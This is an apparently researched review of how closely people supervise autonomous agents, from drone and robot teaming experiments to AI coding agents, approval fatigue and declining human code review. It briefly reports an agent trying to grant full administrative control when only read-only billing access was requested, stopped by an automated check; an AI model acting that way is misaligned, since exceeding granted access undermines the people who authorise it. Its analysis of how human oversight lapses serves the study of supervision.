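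The limiting program was meant to find the right balance automatically. With simulated operators, it helped the colony choose the best site in 52% of runs when the operator was stubborn and 63% when the operator learned from the robots' reports, compared with 33% to 46% under the other two settings. With human operators, it had the worst overall result of the three. People changed their plans and explored in ways the simulated operators didn't, and the program may have blocked useful commands along with harmful ones.

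### Agents that don't need to settle

An agent that obeys each waypoint immediately gains nothing from a pause between commands. The agent in the aircraft game does this and has no neighbours to agree with, so a participant who sees a better place for it to go only loses time by waiting.

Frequent commands can still make such an agent do worse, but for different reasons. The participant may choose a worse route than the agent would have, or call it away just before it reaches a target. An operator who keeps changing a drone's search quadrant also wastes its half-finished sweeps. The operator should let the drone finish useful work but doesn't need to wait for it to stabilize.

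The unmanned vehicles in the MIT experiments fall in between. Their planning software worked almost instantly, but a vehicle that had travelled halfway to one task lost that time if a new plan sent it elsewhere. The experiments didn't separate this loss from the effects of the operator's workload.

Neglect benevolence poorly explains what happened to the seven micromanagers. Bowers and colleagues describe damage to the participants' own aircraft, not an agent that flew worse because its commands came too quickly. Waiting longer between waypoints would have helped those participants by giving them more time to watch their own aircraft.

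## Does the level of control change what the team achieves?

More human control can improve or worsen a team's results, depending on the task. In one experiment, people who occasionally redirected a team of unmanned vehicles found up to 50% more targets than an operator who accepted every plan the software proposed. In another, people identified more targets when drones classified them first. It is easier to tell what caused a difference in these experiments than in the aircraft game, because the researchers set how much control people had instead of letting participants choose. However, some of the experiments still let people decide when to use that control.

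### Letting the agent do more

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, had 41 people supervise four simulated drones that searched several possible convoy routes for soldiers. The drones flew themselves and photographed what they found. The experimenters varied who decided whether each target was friendly, neutral or hostile. Everyone did four five-minute missions, one in each of these modes, in varying order:

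- **Manual:** the participant classified every photograph without help.
- **Advice:** the drone suggested a classification, and the participant still had to select one.
- **Consent:** the drone filled in a classification, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto:** the drone classified the target by itself, and the participant could check and change the result afterwards.

At the end of each mission, participants also had to pick the one route that was free of enemies.

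| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets identified correctly | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Wrong routes chosen (of 41) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants identified significantly more targets in consent and veto modes than in the other two, and reported less workload and stress. In both advice and consent modes, the drone proposed an answer and the participant had to confirm one, but consent mode took one step fewer when the participant agreed with the drone. Participants had about two dozen photographs to process in five minutes, or one every 12 or 13 seconds, and saving that step seems to have helped them more than the advice did.

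The drones missed two of 26 targets and mislabelled two more, so in veto mode they would have got 22 right, or 85%, if the participant had done nothing. People in manual mode did no better than that, while people in consent and veto modes got about one more right per mission. The comparison is approximate because the paper gives the number of targets as 24 in one place and 26 in another.

Rebensky and colleagues also take the route choices as a sign that advice and consent kept people better informed. This evidence is weak, because even if the modes were equally good, four errors would all fall on the same side about one time in eight.

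The results may not apply to people who intervene a lot. Rebensky and colleagues removed six participants who were far from the average in their trust ratings or in how many photographs they took by hand. Participants stepped in by taking a photograph by hand when a drone seemed to have missed something, so the six may have included the people most like micromanagers.

Reducing the number of commands made less difference in a small preliminary study at West Point, the US military academy. For *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*, Aldridge, Errico and colleagues had 22 people move four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation, stopping at three lines. In one version, participants set a waypoint for every robot at every line, 12 in all. In the other, they set one waypoint per line and the robots kept the formation themselves.

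Missions took an average of 4.05 minutes with 12 waypoints and 4.32 minutes with three, and participants rated their workload about the same. Neither difference was significant. The robots had to wait at each line until the participant radioed for permission to go on, so easier commands could shorten only part of each mission.

Formation scores did differ. Participants who placed every robot averaged 9.45 points out of 12, and four of them had collisions. Everyone who set one waypoint per line scored 12, but only because the software kept the robots in a perfect wedge. It automated the part of the task that people found hardest, and the robots were unlikely to make mistakes on flat, open ground. The study had fewer than the 36 participants Aldridge and colleagues had calculated they needed, so it could have missed a moderate difference in time or workload.

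An agent can also handle safety while the operator still decides where to go. In the flight-simulator study by Agbeyibor and colleagues, a person aboard a surveillance aircraft had to identify ships, some of them hostile, while an automated pilot flew. The basic pilot flew a search pattern and followed any waypoint the person set, even within range of enemy weapons. A more capable pilot also followed waypoints but changed its path to stay out of range. With the more capable pilot, the aircraft took less damage but needed longer to finish the mission.

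Whether that counts as better performance depends on the scoring. Agbeyibor and colleagues expressed the damage *D* and the time *T* as fractions of their maximum values and gave them equal weight:

score = 1 − ½(*D*/*D*max + *T*/*T*max)

This score stays the same if damage falls by a tenth of its maximum and time rises by a tenth of its maximum. A real crew would probably accept the delay to reduce the damage, unless the ships were about to escape.

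The more capable pilot also made scores more consistent. Agbeyibor and colleagues report that when participants had little to do, the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores) was 0.083 with the basic pilot and 0.069 with the more capable one. When participants had a lot to do, it was 0.163 with the basic pilot and 0.057 with the more capable one. Busy participants probably differed a good deal in how well they steered away from danger, and those differences mattered less once the aircraft avoided danger by itself.

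Participants liked this arrangement best of the four they tried, according to Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues in *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*, a presentation that seems to describe the same experiment. Participants kept full authority over navigation and could think further ahead.

### What people miss when the agent does more

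The main argument against leaving an agent alone is that its operator may not be ready when it makes a mistake. In Rebensky and colleagues' experiment, the more of the classifying the drones did, the more of their wrong labels participants left uncorrected. In veto mode, participants found fewer of the targets the drones had missed than in any other mode, including manual.

Overall accuracy in veto mode was still high because the drones made few mistakes. Suppose people correct half of an agent's wrong labels in consent mode and a quarter in veto mode. If the agent mislabels two targets per mission, one wrong label remains in consent mode and one and a half in veto mode, a difference that is hard to notice. If it mislabels eight, four remain in consent mode and six in veto mode. Light supervision can therefore look almost harmless in an experiment with a reliable agent.

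Rebensky and colleagues had also told participants that the drones would be wrong about one time in ten. That probably kept people more alert than they would be after months of working with an agent that had never failed.

Agbeyibor and colleagues found a similar loss of awareness. When participants were busy, 70.3% correctly answered a question about the situation with the basic automated pilot, but only 44.4% did with the one that avoided threats. The presentation lists 27 participants, so these would be 19 and 12 people. They explain that operators were less engaged when the aircraft avoided threats on its own. A single question is a weak measure of awareness, but the drop is large.

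At West Point, the result was the opposite. People who set three waypoints answered 92.8% of the situation-awareness questions correctly, compared with 87.6% for those who set 12 (p = 0.02). One likely reason is that placing robots one by one took up attention that people needed for the questions, which the experimenters asked aloud every 30 seconds during the mission. The participants who set three waypoints also stayed involved, because they still had to report at each line and send the robots on. In the flight simulator, by contrast, the automated pilot took over the task that had made people watch the hostile ships.

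None of these three experiments included a complete breakdown of the automation. The thirty-person control task described earlier did, and people recovered worse when the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. Relying on automation can therefore improve a team's performance most of the time but make it much worse when the automation fails.

Whether relying on the agent helps a team overall depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose that, compared with staying closely involved, relying on the agent gains a team 5 points in a normal mission and loses it 60 in a mission where the agent fails. The losses outweigh the gains if the agent fails in more than one mission in 13. A researcher who tests only normal missions would see only the 5-point gain. Some losses, such as a missile fired at a friendly target, are also too serious for gains in other missions to offset.

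### What an operator can add

People help most when they can see something that the agent's software doesn't take into account. In the MIT simulation of unmanned vehicles, for example, the planning software looks for the path most likely to reveal new targets when a vehicle has time to spare. It looks only four waypoints ahead, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. A large unsearched area just beyond the fourth waypoint therefore doesn't affect the path it chooses.

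An operator can see that area on the map and create a search task there. To measure the value of this input, Cummings and colleagues compared nine operators who worked with the software to one who accepted every plan and never added a search task. The nine changed about 30% of the plans.

They found at least 20% more targets than the obedient operator at every prompting interval, and up to 50% more. They also searched up to 30% more of the area when the software prompted them every 30 or 45 seconds. When it prompted them every 120 seconds, they did not search a significantly larger area (p = 0.411) but still found more targets. The targets moved, so part of the skill was knowing which places to search again.

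People did not measurably improve performance on the other two tasks. Tracking targets required rapid calculations about several moving vehicles and targets at once, and the software kept track of them between 79% and 99% of the time. The nine operators destroyed no more hostile targets than the obedient one (p = 0.974). Once an operator had marked a target as hostile, an armed aircraft automatically followed it and waited for permission to fire, so operators had little to improve.

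The 50% figure probably overstates what an average operator would add. It comes from the nine of 31 participants who reviewed plans when the software prompted them to. They performed significantly better than the other 22, whom Cummings and colleagues left out of the comparison. Some of those 22 might have added much less or even made things worse.

The software may also have been at a disadvantage. It could usually produce a better plan every 10 seconds, but the experimenters held new plans back until the next prompt. The nine operators could replan between prompts if they saw a reason to, while the obedient operator waited for the next one.

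*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison with real robots. The researchers based their experiment on the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which robots search tunnels and caves for objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins. Two expert operators, each with about 100 earlier missions, worked with three or four ground robots on three courses. Each course had 16 hidden objects, and each mission lasted 30 minutes.

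Each operator did two missions per course. In one, the operator could direct the robots in any way, including driving them remotely. In the other, the robots explored alone, and the operator could only check the objects they reported.

| Course | Operator | Objects found with guidance | Objects found by robots alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | Second | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | First | 14 | 7 |
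| 2 | Second | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | First | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | Second | 16 | 16 |
| **Total** | | **90** | **79** |

Robinson and colleagues give the last total as 81, probably because they include two objects that the operator confirmed just after time ran out.

More than half the difference comes from one pair of missions. On the second course, the robots exploring alone had trouble with a narrow gap. One got through but didn't continue into the area beyond. An operator said afterwards that driving it a little further, or giving it a couple of waypoints, would have solved the problem. A few seconds of fine control might have added several objects to the team's total.

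Without that pair, the totals are 76 and 72 out of 80. Guided teams did better in three of the six pairs and tied in the other three, which could easily happen by chance. They also covered about 11% more ground and had two safety incidents, compared with three for the other teams.

In two of the ties, one team was faster. On the first course, guided robots detected their 15th object after about 18 minutes, while robots working alone took 27. On the third, robots working alone detected all 16 objects about four minutes sooner than the guided team did. The operator thought the robots had covered that course faster than he had.

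Guidance also took time away from the operators' own duties. They took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a newly reported object when they could direct the robots, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they couldn't. Submitting the object for a point then took another 1 minute 41 seconds, compared with 31 seconds. They also rated the guided missions as significantly more demanding.

The delays lowered the score only if an object missed the 30-minute limit, but they could matter a great deal in a search for injured people. Some of the difference may have come from practice, because the guided mission always came first and the operator had already seen the same objects before the robots explored alone.

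"Guidance" in this experiment was mostly coarse. About 70% of the time, operators assigned tasks or marked areas as priorities and the robots worked out the rest. Operators drove robots remotely for only about two minutes per mission. One operator recalled an earlier cave mission in which robots had rolled over and been damaged because of manual control. After watching the robots explore alone, he concluded that he should "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene".

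Both experiments therefore compare operators who couldn't or didn't intervene with operators who intervened when they thought it would help. They show that being able to intervene can help, especially for people who are good at it, but not that the same people would have done better still by intervening constantly.

### Mixing coarse and fine commands

A team may be able to combine coarse and fine control. Patel, Xu and Pinciroli (2019), in *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction*, tested both with robots that work together to carry objects. An operator could drag the image of an object to its destination on a tablet and let the swarm decide which robots should move it, or could command individual robots. People did better when they commanded objects than when they commanded only robots, and the combination worked very well. That makes sense, because the operator can leave most of the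 job to the swarm and still replace a robot that breaks down.

A follow-up study, *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019), had 14 pairs of people direct eight real robots to push two objects into exact positions. In one version, both people could use any kind of command. In the other, one person used object commands to move the objects most of the way, and the other used robot commands to finish.

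The median pair took 7.93 minutes when they could mix commands and 10.63 minutes when they couldn't, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.109). The published test statistic corresponds to 10 of the 14 pairs finishing faster in one version, presumably the mixed one, and four in the other.

Even if the gain is real, it may come from how people divided the work rather than from the mixture of commands. The restricted version also gave each person a fixed role and part of the floor, so one of them often had little to do. When people could use any command, they worked in parallel, and whoever finished first helped the other. Patel and Pinciroli acknowledge that people used much the same commands for each stage in both versions, so the forced roles were the main difference.

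*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 experiments on people working with AI. It similarly concludes that these teams work best when people can, among other things, adjust the AI's autonomy at different stages of a task. The review doesn't combine the results to estimate how much this helps or rate the quality of the studies, so it is better evidence of what researchers in the field believe than of the size of any effect.

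### How free choice can hide an effect

When people choose their own control level, researchers can find no difference between styles even if control matters to everyone. Suppose that half of all operators are skilled at steering an agent and half are not, and that they would score as follows:

| | Hands-on | Hands-off |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled operators | 1300 | 1200 |
| Other operators | 1000 | 1300 |

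If everyone chooses well, the skilled operators steer and the others leave the agent alone. Both styles then average 1300 points, so a researcher who compares them finds no difference. Yet banning steering would lower each skilled operator's score by 100 points, and requiring it would lower everyone else's by 300.

If styles were assigned at random, hands-on operators would average 1150 and hands-off operators 1250. The researcher could correctly conclude that hands-off control is better on average, but recommending it to everyone would be wrong for half the operators. Letting everyone choose their own style would produce an average of 1300, which is better than requiring everyone to use either style.

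The average also depends on who takes part. If three-quarters of the operators were skilled, both styles would average 1225, so even a randomized experiment would find no difference. To avoid this, researchers can measure skill in advance, or have each person work both ways and check whether some do better with more control while others do worse. Rebensky et al. and Aldridge et al. had everyone work in every mode, but they report averages for each mode, which don't show whether some people did better with more control.

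In practice, some operators choose the wrong level of control. For example, an experiment might have 30 skilled operators, who all steer the agent, and 30 others, seven of whom also steer it and lose 300 points each as a result. The hands-on group would then average 1243 points, and the hands-off group would still average 1300. If individual scores vary about as much as they did in the aircraft game, this 57-point gap is no larger than the standard error. Despite the seven operators' losses, an experiment of this size would fail to find a significant difference about five times in six.

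The null result in the aircraft game could hide a pattern like this, but the published averages can't confirm it.

### When closer control helps

A command is worth giving if it improves on what the agent would have done without it by more than it sets back the operator's own work. Three factors largely determine whether it does.

How much people can improve the results depends on how competent the agent already is. The MIT software tracked targets so well that people couldn't add anything, but its short planning horizon left them plenty of room to improve the search. The robots in the search-and-rescue missions explored most of each course well, then needed help at a narrow gap. Competence can vary this much within one mission, so an operator who keeps one control level throughout will probably give too many commands at some moments and too few at others.

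The operator must also know something useful that the agent doesn't, such as the shape of an unsearched area, the time left in the mission or the likely importance of a target. Being more intelligent than the agent in general isn't enough, because a person who understands a military mission well may still be worse than a drone at calculating when to revisit six moving vehicles. The operator's information can also be wrong, and close control then leads the agent to act on it.

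How much giving a command hurts performance depends on what the operator would otherwise be doing. In the search-and-rescue experiment, operators sat in a control room, and their main other duty was checking photographs, which could usually wait a minute. In the aircraft game, participants were also flying their own aircraft, which could be hit at any moment.

Suppose a waypoint in that game would let the team finish the round two seconds earlier, which is worth 30 points. If the participant's own aircraft is crossing an empty part of the map, looking away to send the waypoint might carry a one-in-ten chance of losing a health point. That risk lowers the score by 7 points on average, so the waypoint is well worth sending. If the aircraft is near a weapon's range and the chance is one in two, the average loss is 35 points, and the participant should leave the agent alone until the danger has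 passed.

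## How closely do people supervise AI software agents?

As people gain experience with an AI software agent, they check fewer of its actions in advance but interrupt it more often. These agents use a language model, a program that produces text and code, to run commands, edit files or use websites. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug in a shop's checkout page would read the relevant files, change some code, run the tests and report back. The best-documented problem with software agents is that people approve things they haven't properly read, whereas the micromanagers in the aircraft game sent too many commands.

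### What takes the place of a waypoint

Researchers usually call the operator of a software agent its user. A user can step in at four points:

- before each action, by approving or refusing the command that the agent is about to run
- before the work starts, by editing the agent's plan
- during the work, by interrupting the agent to correct or stop it
- afterwards, by reviewing only the result, such as the finished code

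Approving each action is the most fine-grained of these forms of control. Unlike an operator who has to think of a waypoint, the user only responds to what the agent proposes. This changes what the agent does only if the user says no, so a user can take part in every step without intervening in any of them.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles that a user can have. It illustrates each role with the same agent and the same request to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

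| Role | What the user does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work | The user looks for reports and data, and the agent suggests searches, summaries and code |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The user gives the agent the reading and keeps the data analysis |
| Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, but may have no way to take over | The agent asks which literature to explore further |
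| Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or needs permission | The user supplies a password and confirms the report's format |
| Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off | The agent delivers a finished report |

"Operator" here means only the role with the closest supervision of the five, not anyone who directs an agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five roles, traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. The roles and the levels share the weakness that one person can be a collaborator on the plan and an approver of commands within the same hour.

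Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. For example, a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step. How closely people supervise an agent therefore depends partly on settings the developer chose.

### What changes with experience

The largest body of usage data comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models and the coding agent Claude Code. When Anthropic collected the data, users had to approve each action Claude Code took unless they changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

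More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

According to Anthropic, beginners rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Suppose each turn contains ten actions. Over 100 turns, a beginner who approves every action by hand answers 1,000 prompts and interrupts five times. An experienced user who has turned the prompts off answers none and interrupts nine times, which is far less input overall despite the extra interruptions.

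Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Guidance helped teams of robots when the person knew something the robots didn't, and about a third of these interruptions fit that condition. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

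It's less certain that experience causes these changes. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusual from the start, and they may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Because manual approval was the default, some of the rise in automatic approval could come from people discovering the setting. Defaults can have a strong effect, as they did on the MIT operators who kept whatever prompting interval they started with.

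The two trends also don't show that the same experienced users both turn off approvals and interrupt more often. The averages could look the same if some users turned off approvals and stopped checking the agent's work, while others kept approvals on and interrupted constantly. That would be much less reassuring than Anthropic's explanation.

Anthropic is measuring its own product, and it has a commercial interest in showing that people can safely give the agent more freedom. It used Claude to classify the reasons for interruptions, and its researchers couldn't check those classifications because privacy rules barred them from reading the underlying sessions. The rates of approval and interruption probably depend less on Claude's judgment than the reported reasons do.

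Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The agent was improving over this period, and people have fewer reasons to step in when an agent is better, so the drop in interventions didn't necessarily cause the higher success rate.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then shortened somewhat. Because the increase was smooth across new model releases, Anthropic concludes that agents could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

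Supervision also seems to loosen as tasks get harder. When other companies' software used Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes mistakenly detected human involvement. Approving each step of a long task soon becomes impractical.

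### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" to describe people answering so many approval requests that they stop paying close attention. If a prompt appeared every ten seconds and took five seconds to read, a user would spend half their time just reading prompts. Anthropic reports elsewhere that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week.

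Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are routine and a careful reader would approve them too, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They may read plans more attentively, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

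A better test is to show people something they should refuse. Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

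Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of this drop could reflect which testers got that far, since those who click through quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. But even if people at work caught three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half of them.

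Users who approve each command may gradually pay less attention because nearly every command turns out to be harmless. Unlike the pasteurization operators who had switched to manual control, these users get new evidence every few seconds that the machine works. Each safe command makes the next one seem less worth reading, until users still approve every action but no longer supervise the agent closely.

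By mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or told it to stop asking before running shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so these figures describe behaviour under a default that many people no longer have.

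The company says that business customers who adopted the check completed about 25% more code changes than those who didn't. These customers chose to adopt it, and they may have been more productive already.

### When editing the plan helps, and when it spoils it

Usage data can't show whether involvement improves the result, because people choose when to get involved. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) instead assigned 248 people to four groups with different control over an agent. The participants used it for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan, then turned each main step into one action. One group could only watch, one could edit the plan, one could correct or replace the actions, and one could do both.

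People used whatever control they had. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who could correct actions, 114 did so at least once. Yet the success rate over all six tasks didn't differ significantly between the groups. In three of the tasks, involvement had quite different effects:

| Tasks done correctly | Watch only | Edit plan | Correct actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
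| Exchanging currency (faulty plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Setting an alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Planning a trip (correct plan, frequent errors in carrying it out) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step. The agent took only one action per step, so it left one out. The tutorial had explained this rule, and splitting the step fixed the problem, but only about one in nine people who could edit the plan got the right result. Among those who couldn't edit it, between 80% and 89% said they trusted the plan, although it failed for all of them.

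In the alarm task, the plan started with a quality score of 5 out of 5, so edits could not improve it and a lower average score was almost inevitable. Worse results were not inevitable, but the share of correct alarms was 20 percentage points lower among people who could only edit the plan than among those who just watched.

For the trip, the plan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could correct its actions could have caught this, but most missed it.

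With the groups pooled, editing raised success by about 11 points on the currency task and lowered it by about 13 on the alarm task. In a mix of only those two kinds of task, letting people edit plans would raise overall success only if faulty plans at least slightly outnumbered perfect ones. Correcting the agent's actions helped more consistently, but the gain was clear only on the trip task.

Editing the agent's plans increased users' mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and getting involved in its actions increased their effort. Users were also less confident in whichever stage they had worked on.

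He et al. conclude that being involved did not help people learn when to trust the agent. Their measure is a little harsh, because it counts trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. The credit card plan was imperfect, but the agent carried it out correctly 78% of the time without help, so trusting it was not foolish. The currency plan is much stronger evidence for their conclusion.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than those people use in 2026. Newer agents probably write fewer faulty plans, so users have fewer mistakes to fix but can still do just as much damage by changing good plans. But people now give agents larger jobs, where a plan can be workable and still not be what the user wanted.

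Calling any of this micromanagement requires knowing how much human involvement a task needs. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring this by running the agent alone, then adding approvals, then advice, and so on until the success rate passes a chosen threshold. This would give researchers a baseline they have lacked. But because the method looks for the point at which people have added enough help, it may miss cases like the alarm task, where no help worked best.

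### When output outruns review

Many developers let an agent finish a task before checking its work. In most software teams, a programmer submits a set of changes as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the shared code. Reviewing an agent's work this way should take much less attention than approving each action, as long as somebody has time to read the pull requests.

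*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The number roughly doubled in ten months. The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

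The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in output gives a rough idea of the numbers involved:

| What human reviewers did | Out of 100 pull requests before | Out of 310 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | about 50 | about 155 |
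| No human review | 11 | 99 |

The columns don't add up exactly because the published shares are rounded. Reviewers as a group commented on more pull requests than before, and the median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but this careful review now covered a much smaller share of the work. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%.

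A reviewer who approves a pull request without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong. Even before the surge, about half of all pull requests were approved without comment. But the median reviewer was now giving roughly twice as many of these approvals, and probably didn't have twice as much time to read.

So far there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The company didn't undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He, Agarwal and colleagues point out that these measures can miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They also describe the company as a favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so its gain in output may be larger than most companies would see.

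Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval. The volume of work seems to explain the decline better than uncritical trust in the agent does.

Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organizations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so it may have come from a few very productive people. For people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early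 2024, before such agents were in use, so fleets can't account for all of the difference.

Supervision may also depend on who submits the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code were accepted faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although one would expect newcomers to need more checking. None of these studies records how carefully people checked their own agents' work before submitting it, so they may understate total supervision.

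### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

A programmer can usually restore the previous version of a file, whereas a participant in the aircraft game who looked away at the wrong moment lost health points permanently. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software is also easy to test before anyone relies on it. When mistakes are this easy to find and undo, checking the result can be as good as watching the work. In medicine or law, though, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it.

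Users of software agents seldom have a vehicle of their own to protect, either. They have other work, but it isn't in immediate danger while they read a command. Supervising an agent too closely mostly takes up their time, so they are unlikely to fail as abruptly as the seven micromanagers did.

Their job gets harder, though, when agents work quickly and one person runs several. Suppose an agent works for 45 seconds, the median turn, and then needs 15 seconds of its user's attention. By the fan-out formula, one person could keep four such agents going, but would have a new piece of work to judge every 15 seconds with no break. In that time, a person can glance at a few dozen lines of code but not understand them.

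Some actions need to be stopped. Anthropic describes three internal cases where its automated check blocked a dangerous step. In one, an agent tried to grant full administrative control when the request was for read-only billing access. If a team's agents take 1,000 actions a day and 0.8% of them can't be undone, a person needs to review about eight a day carefully before they happen. A reviewer who is used to approving everything will probably approve those eight too.

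## What reduces micromanagement without removing the operator's control?

A designer could prevent micromanagement by removing the waypoint button, but then operators couldn't rescue a robot stuck at a narrow gap. Automatic limits on commands can also block useful ones, as may have happened with the simulated robot colony.

Gentler remedies leave the operator in charge but reduce the need for fine commands. Designers can offer coarser commands that people will want to use, like the Priorities mode that most players of the aircraft game wanted to use. They can also have software help decide who is in control or point out what needs attention. Training can change people's habits before the task begins. Most experiments on these remedies measured the team's results and the operator's workload, not how many needless commands people sent, so they are only indirect evidence about micromanagement.

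### Calling a play

A delegation interface, which Miller and Parasuraman described in 2007, lets an operator hand over a whole task and still specify any detail that matters. For example, if the operator doesn't trust the command "inspect the barn" to make a drone circle the barn at a safe height, they can give that command and specify the path and height. The interface works like a sports team's playbook, in which a short name stands for a plan that everyone knows. The US Air Force's IMPACT system uses such plays to let one person direct a mixed team of unmanned vehicles.

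Suppose that an operator with three drones wants a closer look at the barn:

1. She chooses a play called "inspect" and clicks on the barn.
2. The software picks the nearest drone with enough battery, plans a route, and proposes circling at 80 metres for five minutes.
3. She has heard that someone there may be armed, so she raises the height to 150 metres and leaves the other details alone.
4. The software checks that the drone can still do the job and updates the plan.
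5. She approves it. The drone flies to the barn, circles and sends back pictures, and she can change or cancel the play at any point.

This takes her four commands. A drone circling at 10 metres per second with a radius of 100 metres takes about 63 seconds per lap. If she steered it with eight waypoints per lap, she would send one about every eight seconds, or nearly 40 in five minutes.

But designers have to foresee which plays people will need. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, describe a system called Playbook, which gave operators templates for common tasks. They say it worked in an experiment but may be too limiting for complex and uncertain missions. Operators could also be tempted to rework the height, route and speed of every play, which is still micromanaging, though only once per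 task instead of every eight seconds.

Giving fewer commands doesn't always save much time or effort, either. The formation command in the West Point study worked much like a play, since one waypoint moved all four robots, but it made no significant difference to mission time or workload.

### Setting the planner's goals

Operators can also influence an agent by changing what it tries to achieve. In the MIT simulation of unmanned vehicles, planning software scores each possible plan and proposes the best one. Its designers normally fix the scoring formula in advance, but Clare and colleagues let operators change it during the mission by marking goals as high priority. The five goals were covering new ground, carrying out search tasks the operator had created, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. A high-priority goal had a weight of 1, and most of the others had 0.05.

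For example, suppose plan A would cover 80% of the area and track 20% of the targets, while plan B would cover 40% and track 90%. If the planner adds up the weighted scores and only coverage has priority, plan A scores 0.81 and plan B about 0.45. If the operator then gives tracking priority as well, with one click, plan A scores 1.0 and plan B scores 1.3, so the planner switches every vehicle to plan B.

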